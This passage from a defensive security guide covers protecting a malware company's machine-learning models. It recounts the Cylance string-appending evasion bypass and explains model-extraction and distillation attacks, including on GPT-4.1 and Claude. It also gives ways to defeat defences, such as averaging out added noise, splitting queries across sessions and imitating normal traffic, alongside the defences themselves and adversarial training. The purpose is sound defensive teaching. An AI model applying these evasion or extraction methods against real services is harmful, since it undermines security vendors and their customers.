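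This procedure, called attestation, shows which software is running, but the report will still match if the approved software has a flaw. NEAR AI, a cloud company that sells confidential computing for AI models, describes such a case in its *Security Incident Report* (2026). An attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, an open-source inference program the company used, to run code on one of its servers, and on 8 November could have observed the requests the server was processing, including confidential ones.

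The attacker also moved on to systems the enclave didn't cover. NEAR AI confirmed that the attacker downloaded account details for about 100 users from an internal system behind a chat product it had deprecated. The attacker also reached 18 AI agents on an older installation, and logs exposed two customers' access keys. Switching off old systems and keeping keys out of logs would have reduced the damage without any special hardware.

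Similar risks arise when the company uses someone else's service, for example by sending suspicious scripts to a hosted language model. *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, November 2026) reported that attackers had stolen prompts from three companies that host AI models. OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to such companies, dropped the three and removed 125 serving interfaces from its "zero data retention" option. An intruder can copy prompts as they arrive, even if the provider keeps its promise not to store them.

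### The copy on the customer's device

The company has much less control over the copy in its product. If the product works offline, the device must hold both the encrypted model and whatever is needed to decrypt it. A customer with administrator rights can study the program, find the key or read the model from memory while it runs. Encryption and deliberately confusing code slow this down, but the company should assume that someone will eventually succeed.

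Skylight Cyber, a security firm in Sydney, examined Cylance's antivirus product in 2019. The product contained an encrypted model, and the researchers found both the encryption method and the key in the product's code. They could start testing files without the key, because they wrote a small program that loaded the product's own scoring component, gave it the encrypted model and received an exact score for any file they chose.

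Hiding the key better would not have prevented that. Even a perfectly protected model has to return verdicts on the device, so an attacker can still test files against it offline. An enclave on the device would have the same weakness.

The company should therefore treat everything it ships as public. It should leave out training data, notes and passwords, and it shouldn't rely on the shipped model alone for difficult decisions. If the shipped model can't classify a file with confidence, the product can send the file to the online service for another check, preferably by a different model.

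### The Cylance bypass and what followed

Attackers have a direct reason to study the machine learning in an endpoint security product, because it is a defence. The malware company sells such a product and probably also runs one on its own laptops. An attacker who can fool that product offline may get past the monitoring that should protect the training machines.

Once the Skylight researchers could score files, they looked for features that were easy to change and had a large effect. The model relied heavily on text in programs. The product also contained a short list of program families that received special treatment, and one name on it gave the researchers a clue about where the model might be biased. They found that adding harmless text from a well-known legitimate program to malware could make it look benign without otherwise changing it. This worked on all ten of the most common malicious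 programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, disputed the word "universal" and said the technique bypassed one component of the product in certain circumstances. Its own tests found a success rate of 50%, according to CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws. Even at this lower rate, an attacker who doesn't care which malicious file gets through would need to try only two on average.

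BlackBerry fixed its cloud service within three days of the disclosure and prepared an update for customers' devices. It added tamper checks to the feature extractor, changed the model to detect when certain features had too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. CERT/CC expected these changes to stop the published method and make similar ones harder to find. But it thought attackers could "almost certainly" still fool the model by manipulating the remaining features, judging by how easily researchers had fooled similar models in other fields.

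In September, BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reported that the updated product detected every modified file when the testing company SE Labs tried the researchers' techniques and some additional ones. BlackBerry had requested the test, and its summary doesn't give the number of files or the false positive rate, so a stricter threshold might explain part of the result. The test covered the business edition, and a day later Skylight Cyber wrote that the original method still worked on the home edition.

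Arctic Wolf, another security company, bought the product in February 2025 and began integrating it into its Aurora platform, as SecurityBrief UK's *Arctic Wolf finalises acquisition of BlackBerry’s Cylance* reports. That November, Arctic Wolf (2025) announced plans to add predictive models that run on the device. Neither the new owner nor the planned feature is evidence that the classifier is harder to fool. Customers who want such evidence should ask for a recent test with modified malware.

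CERT/CC advised developers to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning. It advised customers to add another layer of detection elsewhere, such as in the email server or web proxy. An attacker then has to get the same file past several systems, and can't practise offline against the ones that run only on the customer's network.

### Checks for an audit

A written policy shows what the company intends to do. An auditor should ask for evidence that the controls work.

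| Check | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Workers that open untrusted files can't reach the model, the training data or lasting credentials | The worker's permissions, and the result of a test in which staff tried to reach all three from a worker |
| Separate accounts train, release and serve the model | A list of accounts with their owners and permissions, and proof that the company disabled the last leaked or unused credential |
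| The company patches its inference software quickly | An inventory with version numbers, and the dates on which the last three critical fixes came out and went in |
| Servers accept and make only the connections they need | A scan from outside the network, and a log entry for a blocked outbound connection |
| Serious alerts reach a person at any time | The record of an unannounced weekend drill, including the response time |
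| An intruder can't erase the logs or find keys in them | A failed attempt to delete entries from the server's account, and the result of a search for keys |
| Enclaves receive the model's key only if they run approved software without known critical flaws | The approved list, and a refused request from an outdated version |
| The product stays useful after someone reads its model | A list of everything in the shipped copy, and a recent test with modified malware that includes the false positive rate |

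## How attackers learn a model from its answers, and how to limit it

The malware company has to answer its customers' queries, and an attacker can use the answers to copy the model without access to the model file. The number of answers needed depends mainly on what the copy is for.

### Three aims

Some attackers want the exact parameters, or at least a model that gives the same output as the original on every possible input. A competitor will usually settle for a model that detects malware about as accurately, even if it disagrees with the original on individual files. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, credit this distinction to Jagielski and colleagues, who argued that training a model on queried answers is a poor way to achieve the first aim.

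A malware author may extract a model only to get a surrogate for preparing an evasion attack. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) lists this use among the ways one attack makes another easier. The surrogate can be much less accurate than the original, as long as adversarial examples made for it also fool the original.

High agreement between a copy and the original does not show that the attacker has recovered the parameters. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) explains that quite different weights can produce the same labels on a test set. Some differences between weights never affect the answers. In the common kind of network the paper studies, doubling everything that enters a neuron and halving everything that leaves it changes no output, and neither does swapping two neurons in a layer. Recovery is therefore called "exact" if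 the recovered weights differ from the original's only in such ways.

### Solving for a logistic regression model

Logistic regression is a simple classifier for which exact recovery takes only school algebra. It multiplies each of *d* features by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and converts the sum into a score *p* between 0 and 1. The conversion is easy to undo, because the logarithm of the odds is the original sum:

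ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*<sub>d</sub>*x*<sub>d</sub> + *b*.

The attacker chooses the features *x* and receives *p*, so each query gives one linear equation in *d* + 1 unknowns (the weights and the bias). *d* + 1 queries are enough if none of the equations follows from the others.

Suppose a classifier has two features and returns these scores:

| Query | Score | Log-odds | What follows |
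|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | *b* = 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | *w*₁ = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | −2 | *w*₂ = −2 |

After three queries the attacker can calculate the score of any input without querying the model again. If a high score means "malicious", the attacker also knows that raising the second feature is the quickest way to make a file look benign. Learning a model of this kind with 7,000 features would take 7,001 queries. According to Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, Tramèr and colleagues attacked logistic regression models and decision trees on real online services in 2016, using the precise confidence scores the services returned.

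Customers of the malware company submit files, not lists of numbers, so the attacker has to know how the company computes its features. An attacker who has taken the feature extractor out of the shipped product can run it on any file. They then need 7,001 sufficiently varied files, but these don't have to have one feature set to 1 and the rest to 0.

If the service returns only a label, the attacker can still find the decision boundary. Starting from one malicious and one benign input, the attacker tests the midpoint, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats. Ten queries shrink the interval containing the boundary about a thousandfold. In the example, two points found this way are enough to show that the boundary is the line *x*₁ = 2*x*₂. The attacker can't tell from the labels whether the weights are 1 and −2 or 10 and −20, but doesn't need to know this to cross the boundary.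 Removing the score increases the number of queries needed from three to a few dozen.

### What exact recovery costs for a neural network

Neural networks are harder to solve because their output isn't a linear function of the input. Most research concerns ReLU networks, in which a neuron passes on positive values and outputs zero otherwise. Such a network is linear in pieces, with a bend wherever a neuron switches on or off. The attacker searches for these bends, uses them to work out the weights in the first layer, and continues layer by layer.

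Copying a model can take little computation when the service returns raw scores. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues report that Carlini and colleagues recovered a network with 100,000 parameters in 2020, using about 3 million queries and less than an hour of computation. That method failed beyond about three layers. The attack by Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight layers of eight neurons each, and the copy's relative error was at most 0.036% on 73% of the input space. They assume that the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any input and receives the output at 64-bit precision. A service that accepts only files and returns a rounded score meets neither of the last two conditions.

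Exact recovery is much harder when the attacker sees only labels. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, described the first attack that works from labels alone. It recovered a network with 100,000 parameters in several hours on one processor core, but its computing time grew exponentially with the size of the network. A month later, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, replaced the exponential step and reported extracting nearly a million parameters. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found an obstacle that the earlier work had underestimated. Some neurons are almost always active, and a single one can stop the attack because finding inputs that switch it off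 becomes exponentially harder with depth. Ito and colleagues proposed recovering such a neuron's weights from the layers behind it.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) then built a complete attack that used only labels, described in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. They note that Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues had used the trained networks' internal values for one step, which a real attacker couldn't do. The targets were networks trained to recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 inputs, but these inputs were random noise rather than pictures of digits or clothes.

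Recovering each of the smaller networks took about 5.3 billion queries, and each of the larger ones took about 106 billion. Although the smaller networks have only about 13,500 parameters, each required well over a thousand times as many queries as the 2020 attack on a network seven times the size. Hiding the scores explains only part of that gap, because the networks also differ in depth. Even so, a company that returns only final decisions, without scores, has little reason to fear exact recovery of a large model through its serving interface.

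### Training a surrogate on the answers

Most attackers don't need the model's exact weights. They query it with inputs that resemble its usual ones and train a surrogate model on the answers. If the answers include scores, they train the surrogate to reproduce them, a technique called distillation. Scores are more informative for training than labels because they show how close a file came to the other verdict.

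In *Caliber*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well an attacker can copy a model from its scores while testing a defence. The target was an image classifier that sorted objects into 100 kinds with 64.0% accuracy. The attacker submitted 25,000 images that were not in its training data and trained three surrogates on the scores. The surrogates reached accuracies of 59.7%, 61.0% and 60.1%. In another test, the attacker submitted 12,042 exam questions to a 7-billion-parameter language model that answered 72.0% of such questions correctly. Training on its scores improved the accuracy of three smaller models by 7.0, 3.1 and 3.6 percentage points.

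An evasion attacker can manage with far less, such as the 100 labelled files in the PDF experiment by Biggio and colleagues.

Large language models usually return text, which is good material for training another model. Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, attacked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by training a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on its answers. After 500 queries, the small model's answers matched GPT-4.1's on 62.3% of the questions in a medical exam, and after 1,000 queries they matched on 68.5%. Llama's earlier training already covered some medicine, so the queries account for only part of that agreement.

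### The dispute over distilling commercial models

In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had distilled their models in this way. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with its model Claude across 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described an attack with 100,000 queries to Gemini.

The US government took up the accusation in April, when a White House memo by the science adviser Michael Kratsios described industrial-scale campaigns based mainly in China. Kratsios also expressed doubt that distilled models' abilities would hold up as companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

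On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that the agencies accused these companies of extracting billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. Chan (2026) adds in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* that the companies allegedly sent requests by several routes to gain unauthorised access, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for developer teams to share. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this.

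China rejected the accusation the next day. The Foreign Ministry called it unfounded and credited China's progress to its own technological strength. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, Chen and Li (2026) report the Commerce Ministry's position that distillation is a neutral method used around the world, including by US companies, and that calling it an attack is a double standard. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the US used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

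Distillation is a standard technique, and developers often apply it to their own models. The US complaint is that the access broke the providers' terms of use, and defending the technique doesn't settle whether it did. The number of requests doesn't show how much the Chinese models gained from them.

Anthropic's figure is the most useful for a defender because 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account, no more than a busy ordinary customer might send.

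### Returning less: labels, rounding and noise

The simplest defence is to return a verdict without a score. This makes exact recovery far harder but does little against surrogates. When Wang and colleagues gave the attacker correct labels and no scores, the surrogate still reached 60.5%, about the same as with scores. Some query attacks also need only labels; Biswas and colleagues mention RayS and HopSkipJumpAttack. Hiding the score can also inconvenience customers, whose security staff may use it to decide which alerts to investigate first.

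Rounding the scores gives only partial protection. With scores rounded to one decimal place, the attacker in the logistic regression example would see 0.7 and 0.1 and calculate weights of about 0.85 and −2.2 instead of 1 and −2. The attacker can correct this by finding where the rounded score changes from 0.7 to 0.8. The true score there is 0.75, so the log-odds are ln 3, or about 1.10. The change happens when the first feature is also 1.10, so its weight must be 1. This search is coarser when features take only whole numbers, but the attacker can make up for that with more queries.

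A defender can also add random noise. Caliber, the defence that Wang and colleagues tested, adds it to the logits, the raw numbers that a model computes before it converts them into scores. The right amount of noise differs between models, since noise that barely affects one may ruin another. Caliber therefore measures the noise against the model's own margin, which is the gap between the highest logit and the second highest. If *S* is the median margin on a set of test inputs and σ² is the variance of the noise, the relative strength of the noise is

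*v* = σ² / *S*².

Accuracy falls along a similar curve as *v* increases, whatever the model. The provider chooses how much accuracy a suspicious account should get and uses the curve to find the necessary noise. Across 25 combinations of image classifier and dataset, the resulting accuracy was within 1.1% of the target on average. Other accounts receive normal answers.

Wang and colleagues set the noise to keep about 75% of the image classifier's accuracy, which fell from 64.0% to 47.2%. The three surrogates then reached 49.3%, 50.2% and 51.5%, roughly ten points less than without the noise. They were still more accurate than the noisy answers they learned from, because errors on different images partly cancel out in training. Milder noise that kept 95% of the classifier's accuracy hardly affected the surrogates. In the language model test, two of the three students gained nothing from the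 attack, and the smallest gained 2.3 points.

An attacker can remove the noise by submitting the same input many times and averaging the scores. Wang and colleagues prove that no method of recovering the original logits from repeated queries does better than averaging in the worst case. With *M* queries the remaining noise has strength *v*/*M*, so reducing it to a sixteenth takes 16 queries per input. In their test, four queries per image restored the surrogate to 56.9%, and 16 restored it to 60.4%, practically the same as with no defence.

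The provider can respond by deriving the noise from the input, so the same image always receives the same noise. With this defense, sixteen repeats left the surrogate at 50.3%. But slightly different inputs receive different noise, so the attacker can average over near-copies. Near-copies of malware are easy to make, because anyone can add a few meaningless bytes to a file. The malware company should derive the noise from the features instead of the file's bytes, which would at least force the attacker to change something the model measures.

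The proof covers recovering the logits for one input. An attacker who trains a surrogate on thousands of different inputs doesn't have to recover any input's logits, and Wang and colleagues say that the minimum number of queries needed for extraction as a whole is still an open problem.

Noise has a more basic drawback for a malware classifier. If it never changes a verdict, the attacker can ignore the scores and train on the verdicts, which worked almost as well in the image test. If it does change verdicts, some customers will get a "safe" verdict on malware. With two classes and *v* = 1, a file with the median margin would get the wrong verdict about 24% of the time. An image service might accept that error rate for accounts it suspects, but a security company would have to be very sure that an account didn't belong to a real customer before adding this much noise.

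### Making queries scarce or expensive

Limiting queries works well against attacks that need millions of them but poorly against attacks that need fewer. The table shows how long various attacks would take using one account limited to 1,000 queries a day.

| Attack | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Train a surrogate like the one in the PDF experiment | 100 | Less than a day |
| Evade a classifier with a typical recent black-box method | Under 1,000 | Up to a day |
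| Solve a logistic regression model with 7,000 features from exact scores | 7,001 | About a week |
| Train an image surrogate like those in the Caliber test | 25,000 | 25 days |
| Recover a network with 100,000 parameters from raw scores | 3 million | 8 years |
| Recover a network with 13,500 parameters from labels | 5.3 billion | 14,500 years |

An attacker with 100 accounts can divide each time by 100, and the distillation campaigns used thousands of accounts. The company can make extra accounts harder to get by checking business details or requiring a payment card, and it can apply one limit to all accounts that share a card or a company address. It can also give new accounts a low limit and raise it as the customer builds a history. These measures don't prevent an attack that needs only 100 queries.

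Proof of work requires the customer's computer to solve a puzzle before the server releases an answer. If each puzzle takes one second, a customer who checks 50 files a day loses less than a minute, while an attacker with 25,000 queries needs about seven hours. But an attacker who rents 100 machines would finish in just over four minutes, so the puzzle has to be much harder for suspicious queries than for ordinary ones. Dziedzic and colleagues proposed calibrating the difficulty this way in 2022. The company then needs a way to tell which queries are suspicious, and some honest customers will get the hard puzzles. Dai and Dong count proof of work among the defences that typically make a service worse for legitimate users. In a malware product, the delay leaves the customer waiting to open a file.

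### Looking for extraction in the traffic

Several defences depend on spotting the attacker first. PRADA, an older detector developed for image classifiers, examines the distances between an account's queries, assuming that an attacker's queries are spaced differently from a customer's. Another detector, SEAT, looks for pairs of very similar queries. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) applied both to text in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, and an alarm from either was almost no help in telling attackers from harmless users. PRADA flagged 49.0% of attackers and 51.6% of harmless users, while SEAT flagged 15.0% of attackers and 14.3% of harmless users.

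Liu, Guo and Dong's own detector examines a window of 1,500 queries at a time. One such window can hold the queries of a single account or of many. A language model first converts each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The detector then compares the window *X* with a sample *Y* of past queries that the provider believes to be harmless:

MMD² = (average similarity within *X*) + (average similarity within *Y*) − 2 × (average similarity between *X* and *Y*).

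MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. If *X* and *Y* come from the same kind of traffic, the three averages nearly cancel out. If *X* contains many queries from an extraction attack, the similarity between the two sets falls and the result rises. The provider sets the threshold by comparing harmless samples with one another and taking the value that 95% of the results fall below, so it doesn't need any examples of attacks.

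The researchers tested 14 combinations of attack queries and normal queries. The detector wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless windows and caught every window made up entirely of attack queries. When attack queries made up 10% of the window, it caught 93.7%, and at 5% it caught 59.0%. The detector needs large windows to catch such small shares. In a test on five of the combinations, it caught a 5% share only 1.2% of the time with windows of 100 queries.

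An attacker who knows about the detector can choose queries that look more like normal traffic. In a test on film reviews, this lowered detection from 84% to 70% at a 5% share. It also lowered the surrogate's accuracy from 76.4% to 67.4%, on a task where guessing is right about half the time. The researchers acknowledge that a stronger attacker might do better.

The detector is less reliable if attack queries get into its sample of harmless traffic. When an attacker supplied 1% of the sample, detection at a 5% share fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When an attacker supplied 5% of the sample, the detector flagged 62.7% of harmless windows. An attacker could cause this by sending queries slowly for months before the provider updates its sample. The malware company should build the sample from customers it knows, much as it should collect benign training files from publishers it knows.

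The normal queries in these tests mostly came from research datasets, each covering one task, such as judging film reviews. Real customer traffic is more varied and changes over time, so the 0.3% rate may not hold. The malware company would also have to replace the text embeddings with file features and test the detector again.

Query attacks leave a different trace from surrogate training. The attacker submits versions of one malicious file until one passes, so the files are unusually alike. The company can keep the features of recent files and look for groups of near-copies, especially groups in which the verdict changes from malicious to benign. It should compare files across accounts, because an attacker can use a new account for each version. Software developers who submit every build of a program also produce near-copies, but most of those are benign from the start.

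### When extraction looks like ordinary use

There is a limit to what any detector can learn from the queries themselves. Let *D* be the total variation distance between harmless windows and windows with an attacker, which is the largest difference in probability that any yes-or-no test can find between them. An alarm is such a test, so

detection rate ≤ false alarm rate + *D*.

If the attacker sends a share ρ of the *n* independent queries in a window, *D* is at most *n*ρδ, where δ is the distance between a single attack query and a single harmless one. A window of 1,500 queries with a 5% attacker share contains 75 attack queries on average. If δ is 0.001, the detection rate can exceed the false alarm rate by at most 7.5 percentage points. If the attacker's queries follow the same distribution as the customers', δ is zero and no detector of this kind does better than chance.

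Attackers can get close to that. In the Caliber test, the attacker's 25,000 images came from the same collection as the test images, and the target's median margin was almost identical on both (3.55 and 3.53). Those queries produced the surrogates with about 60% accuracy. The film-review attacker lost accuracy by imitating normal traffic, but an attacker who starts with realistic data has less need to imitate it. Malware authors can download realistic files from the same sharing platforms the company uses. The company would have to rely on other information, such as the number of queries, their timing, and who pays for the account.

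### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attackers are rare. Suppose the online service has a million users, of whom 100 are attackers. A detector that catches 99% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag

0.99 × 100 = 99 attackers and 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 innocent users.

Fewer than one in a hundred flagged users is an attacker, so if the company closed every flagged account, it would lose about 100 customers for each attacker it removed.

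Catching the last 1% of attackers would barely change this ratio. A lower false alarm rate helps much more. At 0.3%, the rate that Liu, Guo and Dong report, the list would still include about 3,000 innocent users. For half the flagged users to be attackers, the rate would have to be about 0.01%. False alarms also add up over time. If the company tests each user once a week and the results are independent, a rate of 0.3% gives an innocent user about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

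A second check can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the company puts the 10,098 flagged users through another test with the same error rates, and the two tests err independently, about 98 attackers and 100 innocent users will remain flagged. Two tests that both examine the content of queries probably won't err independently, because both would flag, for example, a security researcher who submits unusual files. Checking how the customer pays and how long the account has existed is more likely to add new information.

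The company should therefore respond mildly to a first alarm. It could stop returning scores to the account, lower its query limit or ask the customer to confirm their identity, without changing the verdicts. Wang and colleagues recommend adding noise rather than banning customers for a similar reason, since a wrongly flagged customer keeps most of the service. They add that providers need to check whether the detector flags some groups more than others, and should not add noise where safety depends on the answer.

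### Wasting the attacker's queries

Dai and Dong's defence, Knowledge Trap, lets the attacker keep asking questions but steers them towards useless knowledge. They designed it for attackers who pick topics from one answer and ask about them in the next query. For each field, the defender prepares a honeypot of 1,500 linked facts that are true but of little use, such as obsolete names for parts of the body. The defender uses a small test model to check that learning each fact doesn't improve the model's performance.

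The service gives every query a suspicion score based on its length, on words such as "define" and "explain", and on how long the session has lasted. Once the score passes a threshold, the service adds a sentence mentioning a honeypot topic to its answers. An attacker who asks about that topic gets an answer that leads to three more like it. In a test with 200 queries on medical topics, about 90% of the questions after detection went to the honeypot.

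With 500 queries, the defence lowered the surrogate's average agreement with GPT-4.1 from 44.0% to 37.8% over five sets of exam questions in medicine, finance and law. Dai and Dong compared it with several other defences:

| Defence | Surrogate's agreement | Loss for legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 0% |
| PRADA | 43.6% | 0.4% |
| Watermark | 43.1% | 4.8% |
| Noise in the answers | 42.6% | 2.1% |
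| Knowledge Trap | 37.8% | 0% |

Knowledge Trap's false-alarm rate of zero was measured on 8,242 exam questions. Dai and Dong report that heavy legitimate users came closer to setting off the detector, with 95% of their scores at or below 0.57 and the threshold at 0.6. A provider with many such users might well see false alarms, but the only harm would be an irrelevant sentence at the end of an answer.

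The suspicion score resets with each session, so an attacker can weaken the defence by using many sessions. In the medical test, splitting the 500 queries over 20 sessions reduced the defence's effect from 8.2 points to 1.1, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The defence also has little effect on attackers who prepare all their questions in advance. The malware classifier can't use this defence because it returns a verdict, not text, but the company could consider it for a language model that explains alerts to customers.

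### Watermarks that survive copying

A watermark may help a model's owner prove later that someone extracted the model, but it doesn't prevent extraction. The owner trains the model to give unusual answers to a secret set of inputs, called triggers. If a competitor's model gives the same unusual answers, it is probably a copy.

Copying tends to remove the watermark, because the attacker's queries don't include the triggers. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *T2S* that a model may use different neurons for triggers than for ordinary inputs, so a copy trained on ordinary answers never learns the triggers. In their method, the owner trains a simulated copy on the model's answers, measures how badly the copy responds to the triggers, and adjusts the original so that the next copy will respond better. In a test with images, one round of this sharply increased the share of triggers that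 worked on a stolen model. The original's accuracy fell slightly and then recovered.

Someone who suspects that a copied model carries a watermark can try to remove it by deleting some of the copy's weights or by copying the copy. Mei and colleagues report that their watermark resists such attempts. Watermarks in a language model's text can survive distillation, but Wang and colleagues note that paraphrasing the answers erases them.

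A watermark in a malware classifier is a backdoor that the company plants itself. If the triggers were malicious files that the model classifies as benign, anyone who discovered the pattern could use it to get malware through. The company should instead use harmless files that the model classifies as malicious, and make them so odd that no customer would have one.

The owner also needs access to the suspected copy. A competitor who sells a stolen model has to let people use it, but a malware author can keep a surrogate on a private computer and release only the files that got past the surrogate. The company should assume that such surrogates exist and make its classifier harder to fool with files tested on them.

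## Training a model on adversarial examples

An attacker with a surrogate can search it for weaknesses at leisure, so the malware company needs a classifier with fewer weaknesses. The most widely used way to build one is adversarial training. During training, the program alters inputs to make the model misclassify them, then adjusts the parameters so that the model classifies them correctly. Researchers developed the method on images, and most measurements come from two image collections. CIFAR-10 has small pictures of ten kinds of object, and ImageNet has larger pictures of 1,000 kinds.

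### Minimising the worst loss

Ordinary training lowers the average loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct class a low score. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst loss an attacker could cause. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the objective as

min<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>(*x*, *y*)</sub> [ max<sub>δ ∈ *S*</sub> *L*(*f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x* + δ), *y*) ].

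Here *f*<sub>θ</sub> is the model with parameters θ, *x* is an input with correct class *y*, *L* is the loss and E is the average over the data. The attacker picks the change δ from *S*, the set of changes within the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10 the budget is usually ε = 8/255, so each colour value may change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

For a linear classifier, the attacker's best change is easy to calculate. Suppose a tiny malware model has two features, suspicious function calls (*x*₁) and harmless text (*x*₂). It computes the score 3*x*₁ − 4*x*₂ and flags a file if the score is positive. A malicious file with features (2, 1) scores 2, so its margin is 2. An attacker who may change each feature by up to ε will lower the first and raise the second, which gives

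3(2 − ε) − 4(1 + ε) = 2 − 7ε.

With ε = 0.2 the score is still 0.6 and the model flags the file, but with ε = 0.3 the score is −0.1 and the file passes.

Doubling both weights wouldn't help, because it would double the damage along with the margin. Robustness depends on the margin divided by the sum of the weights' sizes, which is 2/7 here. A model that used only *x*₁ as its score would give the same file a margin of 2, and an attack would reduce that margin by only ε. But if harmless text helps to tell files apart, that model will make more mistakes on unaltered files.

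The same arithmetic explains why tiny changes can fool an image classifier. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. If a linear model's weights had an average size of 0.1, changing every value by 8/255 could move the score by about 9.6.

### One step of training

A neural network has no such formula, so the training program has to search for a harmful change. It usually does this with projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues made the standard method in 2017. For each batch of images, the program does the following:

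1. It adds a small random change to each image, within the budget.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss for every colour value, and moves each value by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a value has left the budget, the program moves it back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
4. It repeats the second and third steps, typically ten times in all.
5. It computes the loss on the altered images and updates the model's weights once to reduce it.

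The second and third steps together are

δ ← proj<sub>*S*</sub>(δ + α · sign(∇<sub>δ</sub> *L*)).

With a budget of 8, a colour value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If it starts at 103 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, steps of 2 take it to 105, 107 and then 109, and the projection brings it back to 108. It stays there unless the gradient changes direction.

Ten attack steps and one weight update take eleven gradient passes, compared with one for ordinary training. An attack step takes slightly less computation than a full pass because it doesn't need gradients for the weights, and Bartoldson and colleagues put the total computation at nine times that of ordinary training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) cite a range of 3 to 30 times in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. They reduced computation by training mostly on shrunken images with a one-step attack, then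 briefly on full-sized images with a three-step attack. Halving the images' height and width cut computation by 75% and lowered accuracy under attack by 2.0 points.

### How large a change to train against

Researchers judge an adversarially trained model by its robust accuracy, the share of inputs it still classifies correctly under a specified attack. For images, that attack is usually AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by how well they withstand it.

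A model trained with a small ε may fail against slightly larger changes. If ε is too large, the attack can change what a picture shows, and the model trains on labels that no longer fit. Bartoldson and colleagues found signs of this even at ε = 8/255. AutoAttack fooled their best model on 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify those altered images. The team judged 727 invalid because too few of the four could recognise the labelled object. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the model.

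Even if people classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy would be only 90.46%. Three colleagues are a small sample, but the result suggests that a perfect score on this benchmark is neither possible nor desirable.

Malware doesn't have this problem, because ransomware remains ransomware however much harmless text its author adds.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinarily trained models. Where accuracy was available for an ordinary model with the same architecture, the robust models were on average 7.9 points worse on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points worse on ImageNet at 4/255. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, they were 14.0 points worse. These averages include old models. The ten most robust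 CIFAR-10 models averaged 93.65% clean accuracy, still 5.85 points below the best ordinary model.

Developers can adjust the balance between clean and robust accuracy. The popular TRADES loss function adds the loss on the original image to β times a measure of how much the model's answer changes when the attack alters the image. Wu, Song and colleagues tried several values of β on CIFAR-10 in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07%. Robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% with β = 3 and fell to 70.69% at β = 6, so raising β from 3 to 6 lowered both.

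Some of the accuracy lost in adversarial training comes from how developers train the model. *Generalist++* (2025) describes a method that raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 64.02% to 65.48% and its robust accuracy by 0.92 points. Developers can also combine a robust network with an ordinary one. RobustBench lists such a pair at 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.25% and 70.69% for a single robust network that also trained on 50 million synthetic images.

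Adversarial training is likely to give the malware company more false alarms. Its attackers mostly alter malicious files, so the training moves the decision boundary toward benign files and past some of them. If the false positive rate rises from 0.01% to 0.05%, a customer with 200,000 files gets 100 false alarms instead of 20. To compare the old and new models, the company should set their thresholds so that both have the same false positive rate, then measure how much altered and unaltered malware each catches.

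### Why fast training can suddenly fail

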